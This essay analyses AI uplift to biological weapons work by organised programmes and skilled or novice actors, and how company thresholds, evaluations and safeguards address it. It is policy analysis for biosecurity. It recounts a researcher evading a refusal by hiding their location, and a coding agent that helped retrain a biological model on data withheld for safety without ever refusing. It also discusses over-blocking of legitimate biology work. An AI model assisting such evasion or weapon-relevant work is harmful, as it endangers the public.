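Audrey Kurth Cronin (CTC Sentinel, 2022) expected the most important new threats to come from scientists with questionable motives, groups backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. State-backed groups fall between individuals and organised programmes, because a state could supply the materials and training that a small group lacks.

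### What AI could add to an organised programme

Organised programmes receive less attention than lone attackers. Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman and Sandberg's co-author Cassidy Nelson, which warns that the focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's estimates also exclude these threats, which he says need a separate analysis.

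A team that already has specialists gains little from AI advice that repeats what they know. It could gain more in areas that none of its members has mastered. Suppose, using invented rates, that a project has ten steps. The team passes eight of them 90% of the time and the other two, for which it has no specialist, 40% of the time. It has about a 7% chance of completing the project in one attempt. If AI raised the two weak steps to 70%, the chance would be about 21%. A team that passed all ten steps 90% of the time would start at about 35%, and would reach about 43% if AI raised every step to 92%.

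An organised programme can usually try again after a failure, so it may be more useful to count attempts. On average, the team with gaps would need about 15 attempts without AI and 5 with it, while the complete team would need about 3 without AI and slightly more than 2 with it. If a programme is likely to succeed eventually, a good troubleshooter mainly helps it succeed sooner.

A programme might also need fewer specialists. In Anthropic's exercises on protecting crops, general microbiologists with AI did about as well as specialists in plant disease, at least on paper. A group that could replace some of its specialists with generalists would recruit more easily, and fewer people could refuse to take part, leave or report it.

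AI could also let the most capable groups do more. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) describes an older distinction between chatbots, which "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised biological design tools, which "raise the ceiling" by helping experts. Agents that can operate the design tools do both. Righetti and colleagues expect experts to use these agents to test many more designs than they could before, which would be most useful to a group with the staff and equipment to follow up the results.

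The RAND study described earlier is the only direct experiment on teams. It found no clear benefit from AI, but its teams used models from 2023 and did no laboratory work.

The history of state programmes gives a better reason for doubt. Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons, Iraq $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A review of her book on Eukaryote Writes Blog reports that these four programmes and Aum's produced little of military value despite their money and staff. She blames much of this on how they were organised. Secrecy forced senior managers to trust whatever their subordinates reported, staff had poor incentives, and people working on different phases of a project didn't share enough of what they knew. Much of the practical knowledge existed only in particular people's heads.

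A troubleshooting model can't fix most of these problems. It can diagnose a fault only if someone describes it honestly, and a scientist who is afraid to admit a failure may never ask. A fault that appears in one phase may have begun in another, and the person asking may not be allowed to know what happened there. In terms of the four-stage formula, a secretive organisation can be as bad at describing faults as a novice, even if everyone in it is an expert.

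A model could help with some of the rest. If it had access to everyone's notes, it might connect a failure in one laboratory with a change made in another, but a secretive programme would have to relax its own rules to give it that access. It could also preserve what a departing specialist knew, but only what somebody had written down.

AI could also make a difference by letting a group do the same work with fewer people. Many of the failures Ouagrham-Gormley describes come from managing a large secret organisation. Five people in one laboratory can see each other's results and need few reports. If AI let a group that small do the work of thirty, the group would avoid some of these problems, but it would also have fewer people to do the physical work and notice mistakes.

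States may have little use for the extra capability. Mauroni argues that governments with biological weapons programmes already have agents that work, and he doubts they would want an AI model to design new ones. That lowers the chance of deliberate use, but a programme can also do harm by accident, as when anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. If AI lets a programme run twice as many dangerous experiments with the same risk per experiment, the expected number of accidents doubles.

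## Skill levels in company thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards that should follow. The biological thresholds in these policies describe what a model could help someone do, so each company has had to decide how much skill to assume that person has.

### Who the user is supposed to be

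The wording for two of the companies comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For Anthropic, hugobowne, in *CB Threat Models*, sets out the lower threshold, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the higher one. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.)

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
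| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of weapon | CB-2: could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | Tier 2: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the work without people |
| Google | Tracked level: helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to risk significant harm | Critical level: helps the same actors enough to add severe harm |

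At the lower level, Anthropic and OpenAI both have in mind people with some technical background rather than complete beginners. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or technology. Righetti estimates that these people, in the middle of the skill range, would account for most of the added risk. The English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study would not qualify. The students in Hong and colleagues' trial come closer, though many science graduates have more bench experience than that trial allowed.

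Both companies' lower thresholds cover helping less skilled people with known weapons, and their higher thresholds cover helping experts with novel ones. Neither threshold covers a model that gives experts a great deal of help with known weapons. OpenAI also has a Tier 1, but it covers only "minor uplift" to experts. This gap matters only if models help experts before they help graduates, because a model that starts helping both at the same time will reach the lower threshold anyway.

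Google sorts people by resources instead of skill, so it treats a virologist and a beginner with the same small budget as the same kind of actor. It has no separate level for states. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at the critical level, partly because the actors likely to gain most from them are unlikely to be able to steal them. This argument would fail if organised programmes gained most, since a state has far better hackers than a lone attacker.

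Anthropic has revised the higher threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas reports that a later version referred to expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and that the May 2026 version replaced this with the test in the table. Anthropic calls the latest change a clarification.

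The two wordings could still give different answers. A model that halved the time a complete team of specialists needed would help that team a lot without replacing any of its members. The new wording better suits a team that lacks a particular specialist, the kind that gained most in the previous section's example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains this focus by describing rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's history of state programmes suggests that bad management can limit such programmes just as much, and replacing a specialist wouldn't fix that.

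### Where recent models stand

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two versions. The public version, Fable, has strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters for users Anthropic has vetted.

Anthropic first took precautions at the lower level in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical backgrounds. It now takes them for cheaper models too. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it treats that model's successor, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

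The higher threshold, CB-2, has been harder to judge. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to meet a threshold based on helping expert-backed teams.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

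In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results. Teams, some of them specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, had 16 hours to write a report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or cited papers that were barely relevant.

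Doing 15 days of work in two is a speedup of about 7.5 times, assuming eight-hour working days. This is a large gain for trained people, but it is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with a group that had no AI. It mattered little under CB-2 because the model still lacked a leading specialist's judgement.

thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never explained what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a remedy. With a single all-or-nothing threshold, any missing ability is a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it. If companies agreed on intermediate levels in advance, partial evidence would trigger extra precautions, and a company would have to justify not taking them. An intermediate level for experts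 working with known weapons would also fill the gap between the present thresholds.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that Google's models were still below its critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the highest scores on the Virology Capabilities Test in April. The companies evidently do not set their thresholds at the same test score.

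When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, its policy is to treat the model as having crossed it, as it did with ChatGPT agent in 2025. Its other main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a "High" threshold with the same wording as Tier 2. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches "High", and while still in development if it reaches "Critical".

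### Which evidence fits which threshold

Companies have mostly used troubleshooting scores as warnings about the lower thresholds. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes virology tests as part of the evidence that led the company to take precautions with the model. OpenAI mentions troubleshooting in two of its tiers. A Tier 1 model can troubleshoot common failures without prompting, and a Tier 2 model gives information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting" and that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere.

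The Tier 2 example is about what the user achieves, which a model's test score can't show. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that can't diagnose a fault can't give the user a diagnosis. OpenAI similarly says that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

Anthropic has also used evidence about experts to judge whether a model crosses a threshold about people with basic training. hugobowne reports that Anthropic considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, which gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. "Even" implies that whatever helps an expert must help a less skilled person at least as much. That is plausible for written work, where a person can hand in whatever the model produces, but much less so for laboratory work, where a short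 hint may be all an expert needs and of no use to a graduate.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons.

The trials in which biologists wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus don't match either threshold exactly, since they combined trained people with a known virus. They would be good evidence for the missing intermediate level. The best evidence for the lower threshold would be a laboratory trial with science graduates who have some bench experience. Testing for CB-2 requires leading specialists to judge whether a model could do their work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relies heavily on such tests with people for CB-2, and that its newest automated test for that threshold dated from May.

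Companies don't base safeguards on test scores alone. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology but received lighter biology filters than Fable 5. Anthropic said this was because Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. These weaknesses matter most in long projects, so Anthropic was apparently more worried about what skilled people could do with the stronger model than about its answers to troubleshooting questions.

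### What happens if a company guesses wrong

A company that waits for novices to succeed may act too late if trained people benefit first. In the invented four-stage example, the novice gains 7 points and the trained person gains 28, so a company that acted only when novices gained 10 points would do nothing about the model. The model wouldn't meet the higher threshold either if the weapon were a known one.

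Relying on trials with experts has the opposite problem, because it could lead a company to greatly overestimate what novices can do. Biologists wrote much better protocols with Claude Opus 4.5, but the novices in the Active Site trial showed no clear gain in real laboratory work.

That mistake mainly harms legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

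If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as Fable 5 did after the August change, these two cuts together would leave 9% of the original blocks. But Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Many of the blocks Anthropic removed were therefore probably on ordinary questions that had little to do with research.

A company can loosen a strict filter within weeks, as Anthropic did. But it may not find out that a filter was too weak until someone has used the model to cause harm, and it can't take back what that person has learned. Companies therefore have good reason to start with strict filters when the evidence is poor, provided they keep collecting evidence and relax the filters when they can.

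### What each safeguard can stop

Companies and governments can filter public models' outputs, reserve stronger help for vetted users, screen DNA orders, and threaten to punish attackers. The ratings below are rough judgements because nobody has measured how well these safeguards work against each kind of actor.

| Safeguard | Lone novice | Trained individual | Organised programme |
|---|---|---|---|
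| Filters on public models | Fairly strong | Weaker, because they can disguise a request | Weak, because they can also use other models |
| Vetted access | Strong, because they have no credentials | Weak, because many will qualify | Mixed, because a state can supply credentials |
| DNA-order screening | Strong if they have to buy DNA | Weaker if they already have the material | Weak if they can make their own |
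| Deterrence | Weak if they expect to die or escape notice | Stronger, because there are few suspects | Strongest against states |

OpenAI designed its filters with novices in mind. When a member of the public asks about sensitive areas such as virology, OpenAI trains its models to give high-level insight that supports experts and to withhold the detail a novice would need. It lists laboratory troubleshooting among the things that could be risky in the wrong hands. This approach is sensible if novices are the main danger, but it does less to stop trained people, who can work out the missing details themselves and use the high-level advice the models still give.

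Anthropic worries more about skilled users. It argues that sophisticated actors can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and that several states probably have offensive weapons programmes that a capable model could speed up. This helps explain why Fable's filters cover whole areas of biology, since a filter designed to detect bad intentions will work best on people who don't know how to hide them.

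Real cases support this worry. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases from roughly the previous nine months in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user at a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user hid their location and tried less restricted models. Anthropic responded to the cases by banning accounts, blocking networks used to get around regional restrictions, and limiting some suspicious accounts to older models.

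These users were trained researchers. Anthropic didn't treat the cases as proof that an attack was close, and the work may have been legitimate. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that such research is linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". They also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat was that AI would make weapons easier for less skilled actors and states. Five cases can't show whether experts or novices are the greater danger. A company's filters may flag a specialist who uses technical terms more easily than a beginner who asks vague questions.

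Filters on one model also don't control what people do with another. Righetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude's coding agent to retrain a public biological model on data its developers had left out for safety. It took a weekend and cost about $760, and Claude never refused. The retrained model did better on the kind of data it had been missing, although the improvement on examples it hadn't seen was not statistically significant (P = 0.10). Other public models were already better at this, so the experiment added little danger, but it shows how AI can supply the programming skill that a safeguard relied on people lacking.

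Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the physical steps, such as mandatory screening by companies that make DNA to order. Screening doesn't depend on who gains more from a model. In the five-step example, AI raised a novice's chance of success from 1.0% to 7.8%. If only one order in ten got past screening, those figures would fall to 0.1% and 0.78%, and the gain from AI would drop from nearly 7 percentage points to less than 1. AI can help design sequences that existing screening software misses, but Righetti and colleagues think it could also help screeners find them.

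Several imperfect safeguards can work well together against novices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that filters stop 80% of novices and 20% of organised programmes, and that DNA screening stops 90% of novices and 10% of programmes. If the two safeguards work independently, only 2% of novices get past both, compared with 72% of programmes. In practice, both shares would probably be higher, because someone who can disguise a question may also be able to disguise an order.

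Deterrence, by contrast, works better against states than against lone attackers, because a state has territory, an economy and leaders to lose, whereas a lone attacker may expect to die. It also depends on investigators finding out who was responsible. They have a short list of suspects if only a few hundred people could have made a particular virus, but if AI allowed millions of graduates to make it, trained attackers could hide among them. AI that helps mainly novices could therefore weaken deterrence against experts too.

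### Letting the professionals in

Vetted access is meant to give scientists the help that public filters withhold. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would judge potential partners on their trustworthiness and on whether their work was beneficial. Biologists can now apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Axios reports that Google is expanding access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity groups, and that Google treats these restricted releases as low-risk.

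The UK government is using the same approach on a larger scale. It is setting up an independent non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money, according to the announcement published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, and Google DeepMind hopes to offer access to its own models. The lab will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

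One objection to vetting is that it admits the people who may gain most. A virologist passes the check and gets a less restricted model, while a beginner fails it. If trained people also gain more from each answer, vetted access could give the most help to the people who could do the most harm with it.

But there are few vetted scientists, and very few of them are likely to want to cause harm. At Righetti's central estimate of 0.3 attempts per million biology PhDs a year, 10,000 of them with access would attempt an attack about once every 330 years, even if the vetting caught nobody. At the top of his range, it would be about once every 33 years. His estimates also imply about 0.6 attempts a year among the 20 million science and technology graduates with enough money to try. That is 200 times as many as among the vetted scientists, so the scientists would have to gain 200 times as much from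 AI to add as many successful attacks.

This calculation has two weaknesses. People who plan to misuse a model have more reason to apply than others, so they could be overrepresented among applicants. It also counts only lone attackers. A state can give its scientists real degrees, real jobs and a plausible project, and could place several of them in a vetted institution. A state programme needs only one working account, so the number of malicious people matters less.

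Vetting also tells a company who its users are, which makes them easier to investigate and may deter some of them. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic now thinks protecting this kind of content requires information about accounts and institutions, as well as enough stored data to spot misuse. Vetting can reveal an affiliation with a military institute more easily than a hidden motive. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, for example, would probably have passed any check on his qualifications and employer. Monitoring users after they get access may therefore be more useful than checking them more strictly at the start.

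Defenders need the help as well. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that AI can help expert teams identify threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster. If trained people gain a lot from AI, keeping it from them would also slow this work. If they gain little, vetted access does less good but also less harm. So whether experts gain more than novices matters little to the case for vetting, which depends more on how many defenders there are for each attacker and whether a vaccine or treatment can arrive in time.

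The UK lab is easier for companies to check than thousands of separate applicants, because it is one organisation with a defensive purpose. But it will also gather skilled biologists, strong models and dual-use knowledge in one place, which makes it an attractive target for a state. The government's announcement covers the lab's funding and partners, but not which staff will use the least restricted models or who will monitor them.
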